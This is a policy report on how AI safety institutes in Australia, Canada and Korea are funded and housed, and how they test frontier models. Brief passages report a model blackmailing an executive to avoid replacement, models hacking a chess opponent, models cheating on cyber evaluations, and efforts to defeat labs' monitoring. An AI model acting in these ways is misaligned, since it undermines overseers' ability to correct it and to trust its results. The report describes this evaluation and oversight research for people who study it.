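# The role of middle-power public research agencies in frontier AI safety

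## Middle powers, public research agencies and frontier AI

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), a middle power is a country that hosts no developer of the most capable models but can still influence how people use them, because it has a large market, sways its neighbours or actively makes rules. Companies in the United States and China build most of these models. Australia, Canada and South Korea build none, though their citizens and businesses use them every day. All three countries have public science agencies with long records in other fields, and since 2023 several governments have also set up small offices to test advanced AI. People who study AI policy disagree about how much these agencies and offices can do to make foreign companies' models safer.

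Developers train general-purpose AI models on enormous amounts of text and other data, and a single model can then write, translate, code or answer questions about chemistry. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, and a *frontier lab* is a company that trains one. The frontier moves quickly, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is far behind it in 2026.

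### Which countries count

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, define a middle power by its position in the AI economy. In all twenty cases, models acquire their capabilities during training under another jurisdiction, and the government can neither license nor tax the company responsible. It has to act later, on the businesses that deploy the model, the public bodies that buy it and the platforms that carry its output. Earlier writers on AI had reserved the term for advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues dropped wealth as a criterion because it excluded countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, whose draft laws would place some of the heaviest duties in the sample on AI providers.

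To apply the definition, they used the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, which is 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. A jurisdiction hosts no frontier developer if, according to outside estimates, no company headquartered there had reached that figure by 30 July 2026. A fixed threshold is easy to apply but will become outdated, since cheaper computing lets more companies cross it while they still trail the leaders.

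Diplomats have used "middle power" for much longer and mean something else by it. Higgott (2026), a scholar of international relations, traces the term to the nineteenth century, when it described European countries that ranked below the great powers. Most Cold War scholars defined middle powers by size, military strength, population and location. *Relocating Middle Powers* (Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, 1993) defined them by behaviour, as states that worked through institutions and coalitions to solve particular international problems. Australia and Canada were the standard examples. Gareth Evans, the Australian foreign minister who popularised the phrase "good international citizen", later judged that both had largely changed course since the late 1990s. South Korea adopted the label this century, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Is Australia a middle power?*.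 Higgott now thinks the "good citizen" image always flattered these countries, and that today's middle powers hedge between the United States and China issue by issue.

The two senses of "middle power" cover different sets of countries. France and the United Kingdom have permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and Higgott finds it somewhat cavalier to call France a middle power, but both are middle powers in AI. Australia, Canada and Korea are middle powers in both senses. The older literature still has some use for them, because much of it concerns what a state with little force can achieve through expertise in a narrow field. Andrew Cooper called this "niche diplomacy", and a government institute that tests AI models looks like a fair example.

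Canada and France fit the AI definition less well because each has a company that trains and releases general-purpose models, Cohere in Canada and Mistral AI in France. Schwab and colleagues treat the two countries as boundary cases and keep them in the sample because neither company reaches the threshold for estimated computation. Each government could still impose duties on its own developer, but those duties would not cover the models that carry the gravest risks.

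South Korea is paying several companies to build national models in an attempt to become more than a middle power in AI, but it is still far from the frontier. Its science ministry announced the results of the competition's second round in August 2026, as Money Today reported in *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026). The best Korean entrant had scored 47 on a capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 61 to 63 for the leading American models. The project's target was 95 percent of frontier performance, which required a score above 57. The ministry called the gap significant and is considering whether to concentrate its limited budget for AI processors on a single developer.

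The United Kingdom is a difficult case because Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Read literally, the test excludes the country, but Schwab and colleagues still count it among the twenty. The best argument for including it is that Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a Californian company that controls its money and computing power. However, Parliament could legislate for the researchers in London, while Australia and Canada have no such power over any frontier lab's main research staff. The British record is the strongest in the group, but it is a better guide to what is possible than to what Australia or South Korea should expect.

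### Why governments want tests of their own

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some evaluations measure dangerous skills. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, according to The New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In red-teaming, testers try to get round a model's safeguards. Controllability tests check whether an operator can still stop or override the model. Uplift studies compare what people can do with and without a model's help, because a model adds little danger if it only repeats information available in any library.

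Frontier labs run many of these tests themselves and publish the results, which creates a conflict of interest. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who created the institute, told The New York Times that companies could not "be left to mark their own homework". Most official rules still allow self-assessment. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found across their sample, 90 provide for it and only 30 allow an independent third party, and some of these offer a choice between the two.

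*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives more practical reasons. Developers follow no common standard of quality or consistency, so officials may be unable to compare two companies' reports. Some tests, especially those involving national security, need information that only authorised government bodies may handle. For example, a company checking whether its model reveals weapons secrets may not know which details are secret.

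Governments also need answers to questions that companies have little reason to ask. Officials must decide how to protect banks or electricity networks from attacks that AI makes easier, and no lab writes its safety report for that purpose. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute accordingly states its goal as enabling governments to understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them, and its British counterpart's original mission was to minimise surprise.

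A government that runs its own tests still depends on the companies. According to The New York Times, the British institute's researchers receive no information about how the labs train their top models, and they test the models that companies choose to submit. Private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test frontier models before release, by agreement with the developers, so a public institute has to offer something they cannot. Access to state secrets is the clearest candidate, and direct contact with the ministers who would have to respond is another.

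AI safety institutes are recent. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, who told him that the pace of progress had surprised even the people responsible for it. His government's Frontier AI Taskforce then became the AI Safety Institute, which he announced that November at the Bletchley Park summit. The United States announced its own institute at the same meeting. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. Canada included money for an institute in its April 2024 budget. At the Seoul summit that May, governments signed the Seoul Declaration, which commits them to advancing the science of AI safety. South Korea announced an institute there, and the American commerce secretary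 launched an international network of institutes, whose first members were nine countries and the European Union. Australia signed the declaration and joined the network but did not open an institute until 2026.

### Research agency, safety institute, regulator

Public discussion often confuses AI safety institutes with regulators. When Australia's government promised its institute, iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* described it as an "industry watchdog" that would ensure AI companies complied with Australian law. The AI Safety Institute now describes a more modest role, which is to analyse and test models, support the regulators and agencies that deal with AI harms, and represent Australian interests abroad. Schwab and colleagues record no enforcement powers for it.

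A *public research agency* is a government-funded science body with a broad programme. Australia's is CSIRO, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation, which employs several thousand people in fields from farming to radio astronomy. AI safety is a small part of its work. CSIRO has its own statute and board, which give its scientists some independence from the minister, and it has no authority over any AI company. It is a technical partner to Australia's AI safety institute, which is part of the industry department. Canada's National Research Council and Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) are also public research agencies. Canada also keeps its safety institute separate from its research agency. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported in 2024 that the government would house the institute in the federal innovation department.

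An *AI safety institute* is smaller, more specialised and closer to ministers. The British one, now named the AI Security Institute, lists more than 100 technical staff with experience in industry, universities and nonprofit labs, and its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute can ask a company for a model, test it and publish the findings, but it cannot order changes, and no statute sets out its mandate. It developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Prime Minister Burnham merged with the Department for Business and Trade in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS*, 2026). A body without its own statute has little protection against such reorganisations.

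Independence from the industry is a separate issue, and a sensitive one because so many recruits come from the labs. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the organisation's position as delicate amid growing calls for regulation. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access has reason to be wary of becoming their regulator.

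A *regulator* can compel developers to comply. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and impose fines under the European Union's AI Act. Eleven of the jurisdictions in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues have some kind of evaluation body, but only the AI Office can act on what it finds. The British institute has the testers but lacks this authority. The AI Office is not very independent, since it sits inside the Union's executive, and critics cited by Schwab and colleagues say its staff and budget are too small for its powers.

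An institute's name is a poor guide to its role. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name without gaining new powers. Schwab and colleagues report that Canada has renamed its institute after "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", but the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), an October announcement, still refers to the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

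### What such bodies might contribute

A public science body in Australia, Canada or Korea could try to make frontier models safer in several ways. It could test the models itself or share the testing with other countries' institutes. It could negotiate access to a model before its public release. It could supply computing power and safety research, and help write the technical standards that developers follow. It could lend its expertise to regulators with legal powers over companies based abroad. Its government could also bargain with the labs by granting or withholding something they want.

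Knowing what a model can do has some value even if the model does not change. For example, a government that learns early what a new model can do to a bank's defences can warn the bank. Anton Leicht, a policy writer whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out at length, thinks middle powers should accept roughly this role because they have little prospect of constraining how the labs build their models. In his view, the practical work lies in governing how people at home use them. Whether that is too pessimistic depends on which of these contributions change what frontier labs do and which only add to what the country knows.

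## What Australia, Canada and Korea have set up

All three governments put their AI safety institute inside an existing organisation. Australia's is a branch of the industry department. Canada's is a small policy office in the equivalent department, and it pays scientists elsewhere to do most of the research. Korea's is a laboratory within the research agency ETRI, with its own researchers. None of the three has power over companies. The choice of host affects whom an institute can hire, how freely its scientists can work and how soon a minister hears their findings.

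### Australia: a branch of the industry department

Australia was the last of the three countries to announce an AI safety institute. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, announced it on 25 November 2025 in a joint media release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, eighteen months after the country signed the Seoul Declaration.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a file of ministerial briefings released under freedom-of-information law, gives the fullest account of the institute's design. The institute belongs to the department's Technology and Digital Policy Division and has four teams. Only the Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests models, and it also does safety research. The other three mostly serve the rest of government: the Emerging AI Risks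 team watches for new capabilities and current harms, the AI Risk Advisory team advises agencies and deals with outside experts and the intelligence services, and the AI Regulatory Engagement team takes requests from regulators and tracks whether they act on the risks. In February 2026 officials told ministers that the institute has no statutory powers and will not run an advice service for the public.

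The Australian government gave its AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years from 2025-26, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029-30. The first year's share was only A$3.5 million, as Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*. If, as a rough assumption, a public servant costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, A$7.9 million would pay for about 30 people, with nothing left for computing.

The department planned to have in-house testing of frontier models running by 30 April 2026. The institute became operational on 2 June, according to Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption*. Kate Conroy, a philosopher who had led AI work for the Royal Australian Air Force, had become its general manager only in May. In July Charlton told a Sydney conference that testing had begun and that Professor Paul Salmon would join to lead research on safety science.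 He also launched two research projects, as Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young reported in *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*. One, with CSIRO, is on how people can oversee AI models. The other, with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, is on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision.

Australia's AI Safety Institute has been operating for six months, which is too short a record to judge. Some of the testing listed on its website took place before the institute existed, because Australian researchers had already joined exercises run by the international network of institutes.

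The institute remains a technical adviser with the same mandate, but two decisions in the second half of 2026 changed the bodies around it. On 15 July the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet opened its own Office of AI, which will design and legislate a national AI standard, according to the department's *Office of AI*. This moved a good part of the policy work that the institute might have influenced within its own department to another one. In November the government promised a separate regulator with power to impose penalties, which would work alongside the institute, as White reported in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

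### Canada: a policy office that commissions research

Canada's government launched its AI safety institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. An office in the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, coordinates policy and handles relations with other countries. The institute runs its research through two channels.

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, manages projects that scientists propose themselves. It is a registered charity that funds researchers across many disciplines, and it receives C$27 million for this programme (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). A research council with members from CIFAR, the National Research Council and Canada's three national AI institutes guides the spending. The National Research Council runs separate projects whose subjects the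 government chooses, with priorities that include cybersecurity and national security.

So more than half of the original budget goes to a charity. If both sums cover the same five years, that leaves C$23 million, or C$4.6 million a year, for the policy office and the National Research Council together. That is less than Australia's branch will have per year on average.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, reports that the National Research Council had started 13 projects. Their subjects include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks and evaluations for AI models. The work on agents and evaluations could affect how frontier labs build or release their models. Deepfake detection and robotics are useful to Canadians but have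 little to do with those decisions. The count doesn't measure quality, and 13 projects on this budget must be small.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute has published little under its own name for a general audience. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, appeared in July 2026, twenty months after the launch. The institute describes its work as combining in-house expertise and outside research, but most of its money appears to go to outside research.

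That balance may soon shift. The national AI strategy of June 2026 includes another C$50 million for the institute, as McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the expansion would let it conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models", and Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures* also mentions emerging risks and technical research. The institute mainly commissions studies, so it will need testers and computing power for this work, or a partner that has them. The strategy also offers C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses, which suggests that commercialization is a higher priority for the government.

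### Korea: a laboratory inside a research agency

Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. ETRI's *Organization* page lists it among the agency's laboratories. It began with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to have 18 by January 2025 and eventually about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. A consortium of 24 Korean companies, universities and other bodies started working with it the same day.

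Kim, the director, told reporters that the institute would be a collaborative body and "not a regulatory agency". He also promised to help Korean AI companies expand abroad without obstacles. These aims can support each other, since a Korean firm may sell more easily in Europe if a respected laboratory has tested its product. But they could conflict if the laboratory found a serious problem with a national champion.

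The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* chart shows a research support section and three research sections. One covers policy, foreign partners and national security, another develops and runs evaluations, and the third does more basic research. According to its *AI Safety Assessment*, the institute first decides which risks need attention at national level, such as models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could deceive their operators or copy themselves without permission. Staff then develop indicators and test methods for each risk, and build the datasets and software to apply them. The institute's mandate is more clearly about testing than the Australian or Canadian one.

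Korea is also the only one of the three countries with a statute that provides for its institute. The AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety institute but does not make the institute a regulator.

The laboratory seems to have reached its planned size. About 30 of its researchers attended a January 2026 workshop in Pangyo on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's account (2026). Attendance is weaker evidence of staff numbers than a payroll, but the figure matches the plan. Eleven Americans also attended, from the State Department, two national laboratories and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the laboratory's American counterpart. Their attendance suggests that the US government regards the laboratory as a serious partner on a subject where officials choose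 their partners carefully.

Kim told MLex, a regulatory news service, that sharply higher funding in 2026 would pay for more testing capacity (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*).

Some of the output is less technical. The Korea AI Safety Institute's fourth *AI Safety Forecast Report* (2026) analysed news coverage from February to April 2026 to find the terms most central to the discussion of AI safety, and "governance" ranked first on all three of its measures. This may help officials who follow the debate, but it covers the press rather than any model. The institute's record of actual tests is considerably stronger and belongs under evaluation capacity.

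### Money and staff beside the United Kingdom

The table gives budgets in Australian dollars per year, with multi-year sums averaged over the years they cover. Canadian dollars are counted as equal to Australian ones, since the two currencies have stayed within about 15 percent of each other in recent years. Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, does the same. The British figure comes from Dudley-Nicholson, who gives it in Australian dollars. Weatherall reports about A$460 million for the British institute in the 2025 spending review, which is nearly the same annual amount if it covers four years.

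| | Australia | Canada | Korea | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | June 2026 | November 2024 | November 2024 | November 2023 |
| Host | Industry department | Industry department | ETRI, a public research agency | Science department, part of a larger business department since July 2026 |
| Budget as announced | A$29.8m over four years | C$50m over five years, and a further C$50m in June 2026 | Sharp increase for 2026, amount not stated | About A$120m a year |
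| A$ million per year | 7.5 | 10, before the 2026 money | No comparable figure | 120 |
| Staff | Still recruiting in mid-2026 | Small policy office, with most researchers elsewhere | About 30 researchers | More than 100 technical staff |
| Main source of expertise | Own testers, CSIRO, Australian Signals Directorate | CIFAR grant holders, National Research Council | Own laboratory | Own teams |
| Power to compel companies | None | None | None | None |

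On these figures, the British institute has about 16 times Australia's budget and 12 times Canada's original budget. Population explains part of the gap, but the United Kingdom still spends roughly six times as much per resident as Australia and seven times as much as Canada. If Canada's new C$50 million also runs for five years, its annual budget will double, and the British institute's will be six times as large.

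Korea is harder to compare without a budget figure. It has perhaps a third as many researchers as the British institute has technical staff, or fewer. That would still put it much closer to the British institute than Australia or Canada in the number of people who can run tests.

### What each host offers, and what it costs

Ayres told an interviewer that the institute would be "in the heart of government", working in his own department. This lets a branch head brief a minister the same day and see whether regulators act on a warning. The institute also works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, which has information about foreign hackers that no university could get.

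The drawback is that officials who test AI work beside officials whose policies depend on people using it. The department plans to communicate the institute's findings to industry and the public mainly through the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to adopt AI. This makes practical sense because the centre has a mailing list and established contacts. But if the testers found that a model popular with Australian businesses was easy to misuse, the job of telling those businesses would fall largely to the body that had encouraged them to adopt AI.

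Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argued in a policy paper shortly before the launch that an institute would need to be well resourced and independent (Chaney, 2025). Ayres later told senators that he had no doubt his department would give him "frank and fearless advice". It may well do so, but such advice to a minister is usually private, so it does not help a hospital decide which model to buy.

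Canada's design gives scientists the most freedom, because researchers funded through CIFAR propose their own questions and remain employees of their universities. This would make it awkward for the department to suppress a finding it disliked, but also hard for it to get a quick answer. If the cabinet wanted to know within days what a new model could do to the banking system, a grant programme could not help, and the National Research Council could help only if it already had the right people on a related project. The investigator-led route was not designed for emergencies, but it builds a pool of experts who may be valuable in five years.

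Korea's safety laboratory has scientific colleagues on site and some distance from day-to-day politics. Its parent institute, ETRI, also has two laboratories for AI research, which could help because people who build models know how they fail. However, ETRI exists partly to help Korean industry, and the safety laboratory has to judge the same kind of technology that ETRI produces.

Australia and Korea have both had difficulty hiring, for different reasons. Australia has to follow public service rules, and the department warned ministers that recruitment would therefore take several months. In return, staff are subject to the government's standard checks on security and conflicts of interest. Korea's institute could start at once with people on loan, but Asia Business Daily linked its early staff shortage to its status as an ETRI affiliate. The newspaper contrasted this with the British institute,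 which had about 130 staff in 2024 and reportedly paid as much as 200 million won (roughly A$220,000) a year. Canada avoids much of the problem by paying people who already have jobs, but they cannot immediately set aside their other work when a new model appears, and what they learn stays mostly outside government.

Each institute opened between six and seven months after its government publicly committed to it, so none of the three hosts made the launch itself much quicker.

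Korea's institute has been through the most disruptive change of government. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose government founded the institute, declared martial law six days after it opened and lost office as a result. The opposition's candidate, Lee Jae-myung, became president in June 2025. The institute kept its director and gained funding, which is better evidence of its durability than the terms of a founding document would be. Canada's institute has survived a milder change, from Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney of the same party, and its agreement with CIFAR would make a sudden closure more complicated.

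Such arrangements can be fragile even when the same party stays in power, as in Australia. Ed Husic, the previous industry minister, had planned mandatory guardrails for risky uses of AI and a permanent expert body to advise on them. Under Ayres, the department dropped the appointments, and a spokesperson said a "more dynamic and responsible approach" had superseded the idea, according to Startup Daily. The safety institute, which was part of that new approach, has been promised permanent funding from 2029-30 but has no statute, so a later minister could close it in the same way.

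### Singapore, Japan and France

Other middle powers have tried variants of these designs. Singapore put its institute in a university, at Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre, with a budget that Weatherall puts at about A$11 million a year. Japan's institute sits in a government agency for information technology and had about 30 staff in December 2025. A ruling-party committee then proposed doubling that number, with the British institute as the benchmark. According to a briefing from Japan's Cabinet Office, the committee also wanted every ministry to lend the institute staff, the institute to be free to pay more than civil service rates, and the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for it. The committee seems to have concluded that the original design had made hiring too hard. France created the least new structure. Its national institute for AI evaluation and security,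 which dates from January 2025, has no legal identity of its own. It links existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computing research institute Inria, under the direction of the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry.

### Whether they are too small to matter

The size of the Australian institute's budget has become a political issue. David Pocock, an independent senator, asked Ayres in a committee hearing why the institute would receive so much less than its British and Canadian counterparts. Ayres called the investment substantial and said the institute would grow stronger over time. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026) proposes A$100 million a year, about 13 times the current average, and notes that the federal budget is A$735 billion. Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney,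 reports that a much larger budget had strong support at the July conference where Charlton spoke. The audience were AI safety specialists, who can be expected to favour more money for their field but also know best what the work costs.

Industry spending is a poor yardstick for these budgets, though critics often use it, because testing a model costs far less than training one. Weatherall notes that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. The British institute's budget is less than half a percent of that, yet the institute produces tests that labs and governments take seriously. A bigger concern is that a team may need to reach a minimum size to be useful. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control each need different specialists, and new models arrive every few weeks. A team that can examine only one of these risks in one model at a time will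 usually be late in testing the other risks and models.

The usual reply is that a small unit can borrow what it lacks. Canada's department says it designed its institute around existing resources, and Australia is doing the same with CSIRO and the Signals Directorate. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* lists spending measures that include A$29.8 million over four years for Australia's institute and A$233 million over two years for CSIRO. These sums make borrowing seem sensible, since even a small share of CSIRO's effort could be worth more than the institute's whole payroll.

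But the government granted that A$233 million under the heading of "sustainability", to maintain CSIRO's existing research and plan for consolidating its property. CSIRO is therefore unlikely to have many spare AI specialists to lend, and its specialists will have their own projects and managers. The two Australian collaborations announced in July are a reasonable start, but both are research projects, without the deadlines involved in testing a new model before millions of people use it.

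CSIRO, Canada's National Research Council and ETRI can lend a small institute statisticians, security engineers and people who know how to run a careful experiment, but none of the three agencies has trained a frontier model. The institute therefore still needs a few people of its own who have worked closely enough with such models to know what to test for, and the labs can most easily outbid it for those people.

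## Evaluation capacity: what it takes to test a frontier model

Evaluation capacity here means the ability to produce a finding about a model that other people can rely on. Those people may be ministers, a bank's security team, a foreign government or the developer itself. In April 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) had to tell organisations what Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, meant for their defences. Its main evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had found that Mythos was the first model to link separate hacking tasks into a complete intrusion by itself (ASD, 2026). ASD interpreted the British results competently but reported no test of its own, so Australia was relying on Britain's evaluation capacity in this case.

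Anyone with an account and some programming skill can run a published benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. But developers may train on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and good models soon reach the maximum score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, and 39 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Some of that gap may reflect harder tasks. Still, an official who saw only the first score would badly misjudge the model.

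### From a risk to a finding

An evaluation starts with choosing a risk narrow enough to test. Korea's institute gives priority to weapons and loss of control, but even a question like "could this model help someone make a biological weapon?" is too broad, because the answer depends on who is using the model and which part of the work they can't already do. It helps to choose a question whose answer someone has promised to act on. For example, OpenAI's safety policy defines "Critical" as its top level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Outside evaluators can test for either ability and compare their results directly with OpenAI's own rating.

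Testers then build tasks that stand in for the risk. In cybersecurity, the most realistic tasks are *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. One example is The Last Ones, the British AI Security Institute's 32-step corporate attack. Experts arranged its weaknesses in a sequence for models to find, and the institute acknowledged that its ranges lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. Completing such a range shows that a model can follow an existing route, but it doesn't show whether the model could find one in a network whose owners had tried to leave none, which is harder to test.

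Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call *elicitation*. A model may fail because it can't do the task, or because it had poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computing time. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of its publications, describes research in which raising the usual limits on computing changed how capable the models appeared, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to move. So a success is usually better evidence about a model's ability than a failure. Two agencies can also test the same model and accurately report different results.

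A test is easy to score when the model either reaches the target machine or doesn't, but advice on a chemistry problem is much harder to score because an answer can be fluent, mostly correct and still useless in a laboratory. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often use another AI model to grade the answers and then have to check its grading. The British institute has published a statistical method for doing that check.

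Someone also has to read the logs, the full record of what the model did. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut can get full marks without having the skill the task was meant to measure. Logs can also show that a capable model failed because a tool was broken. Long runs produce far more text than a small team can read, so the institute has released open-source software that helps evaluators find the passages worth examining.

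The last step is reporting uncertainty, which press coverage often omits. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* mentions a British test in which an OpenAI model completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the standard 95 percent interval for the model's success rate runs from about 3 to 56 percent. Ten attempts can therefore barely distinguish a model that succeeds once in thirty tries from one that succeeds half the time, though the two pose very different threats. The interval also accounts only for chance, so a careful report has to discuss in words whether the cyber range was unrealistic or the elicitation poor.

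### The ladder of access

What testers can learn also depends on what the developer lets them see. The table lists the kinds of access roughly in order of how much the company gives up, from least to most.

| Access | Questions a tester can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How does the released product behave, including in local languages? Can users get round its safeguards? | What the model could do if it did not refuse |
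| Early access | The same questions, while the company can still change or delay the release | The same, and whether the final version will differ |
| Safeguards removed | How much can the model do when it cooperates fully? | Why it acted as it did |
| The model's reasoning | Did it suspect a test, cheat knowingly or plan to deceive? | Whether it behaves the same way inside the company |
| Internal company records | What did training involve? What went wrong in internal use? Did the company follow its own safety policy? | Anything the company itself never recorded |

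Early access gives an agency more time to test a model, and deeper levels of access let it test more thoroughly. A company can offer one without the other, for example by letting an agency remove the safeguards only after release. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards and read its reasoning.

Going from early access to access without safeguards matters most when testing for dangerous skills. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own tests that try to trick a model into helping with hacking, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone testing both models through the public interface could easily conclude that Astra was less dangerous, and in a sense it would be while the safeguards held. But a government preparing for someone to break the safeguards or steal the model needs to know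 what the model can do without them.

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working out what to do. OpenAI says it monitors this text throughout GPT-6 Astra's work. It also says the model must pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it acts as intended, before staff may use it internally. An outside tester with access to the same text could look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. This evidence is helpful but can mislead, because a model's written reasoning does not always match what drives its behaviour.

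Internal records are the hardest to get. Without them, even the British institute can't check whether a model saw similar tasks in training. The institute does have some access at this level, as one of its teams has tried to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies run on their own models.

### Korea's 42 models

The science ministry told Money Today that the Korean institute had evaluated 42 models from Korean and foreign developers by August 2026. Some of the tests covered offensive hacking. The institute had tested none of the models before release, because Korea had no legal or institutional channel for companies to hand over a model early. The ministry did not say whether it would create one.

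Korea's laboratory of about 30 researchers tested 42 models in about twenty months, or about two a month. Britain's AI Security Institute, with a much larger staff, counted "more than 30 frontier systems" in its first two years. These figures don't mean that Korea does more testing, because a laboratory of that size working at that rate must rely heavily on standard test sets, while the British figure includes studies that took many people several months. Korea's broad coverage is useful to a government that wants to know what its citizens are using.

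More surprisingly, the institute had not tested any Korean model before release. The government subsidises several national developers, so it could have made early access a condition of the money. The institute could then have practised on unreleased models without having to persuade a foreign company.

The Korean evaluation with the fullest public results tested Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from Kakao, which runs Korea's dominant messaging app. The ministry announced the results on 29 December 2025, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Edaily names the institute and TTA, a Korean standards and testing body, as the ministry's partners. They ran Kanana through several safety benchmarks using Korean tools, and it scored higher than two foreign models of similar size, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3.

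Kanana's win is less impressive than it sounds, because both foreign models dated from mid-2024 and Kakao could draw on well over a year of further progress in safety training. All three models were small and far from the frontier. Being "safer" on such benchmarks mainly means giving fewer harmful answers, which is little evidence of what a determined user could get out of a model. A ministry that promotes Korean AI also had reason to welcome the result, although that does not make it wrong.

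The ministry presented the exercise as a way to build the skill and tools for testing more capable systems, and it makes sense as a rehearsal. Most safety test sets are in English and miss harms that depend on Korean law, slang or social norms. Kakao helped develop AssurAI, a Korean test set covering text, images and video, and now tests its own models on it, Edaily reports. This is a modest case of safety testing changing what a developer does. Kakao's role also raises a question about independence, since a developer that helps write a test knows better than its rivals what earns a high score.

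The Korea AI Safety Institute kept its results private for most of its existence. In June 2026 it decided to publish them gradually, including more detail on the foreign and open-source models it had tested. Publishing the results matters more for evaluation capacity than testing another ten models would, because people outside the government can't rely on findings they can't read.

The ministry also told Money Today that governments very rarely published evaluations of commercial models. It counted only two from Britain, both done with the United States, and none from Canada or Australia. The British count is too low. Besides joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute lists evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and an alignment study that included an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5.

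### Australia's first tests

Australia's institute has reported much less. In his July speech, Charlton named none of the models it had tested and gave no results. The alarming cases he cited came from other people's experiments, as Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young describe. In one, Anthropic gave a model control of a fictional company's email, and the model blackmailed an executive who planned to replace it. In another, models told to beat a strong chess program hacked it instead.

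Australia's institute had opened only the month before, so it could hardly have done better. A week before opening, it signed an agreement with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, to share research findings and work together on good practice in evaluation. This is a sensible way to learn how to test models, but the AI Security Institute's summary of the agreement does not mention access to unreleased models. Australia may therefore learn the methods well before it gets any new models to test.

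### The British test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the British AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which shows what the upper rungs of the ladder make possible. The paper examines whether a model working alone can find and use a way into a company network when security experts have reviewed the design and nobody has planted a weakness. For the test, the institute built a new cyber range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research.

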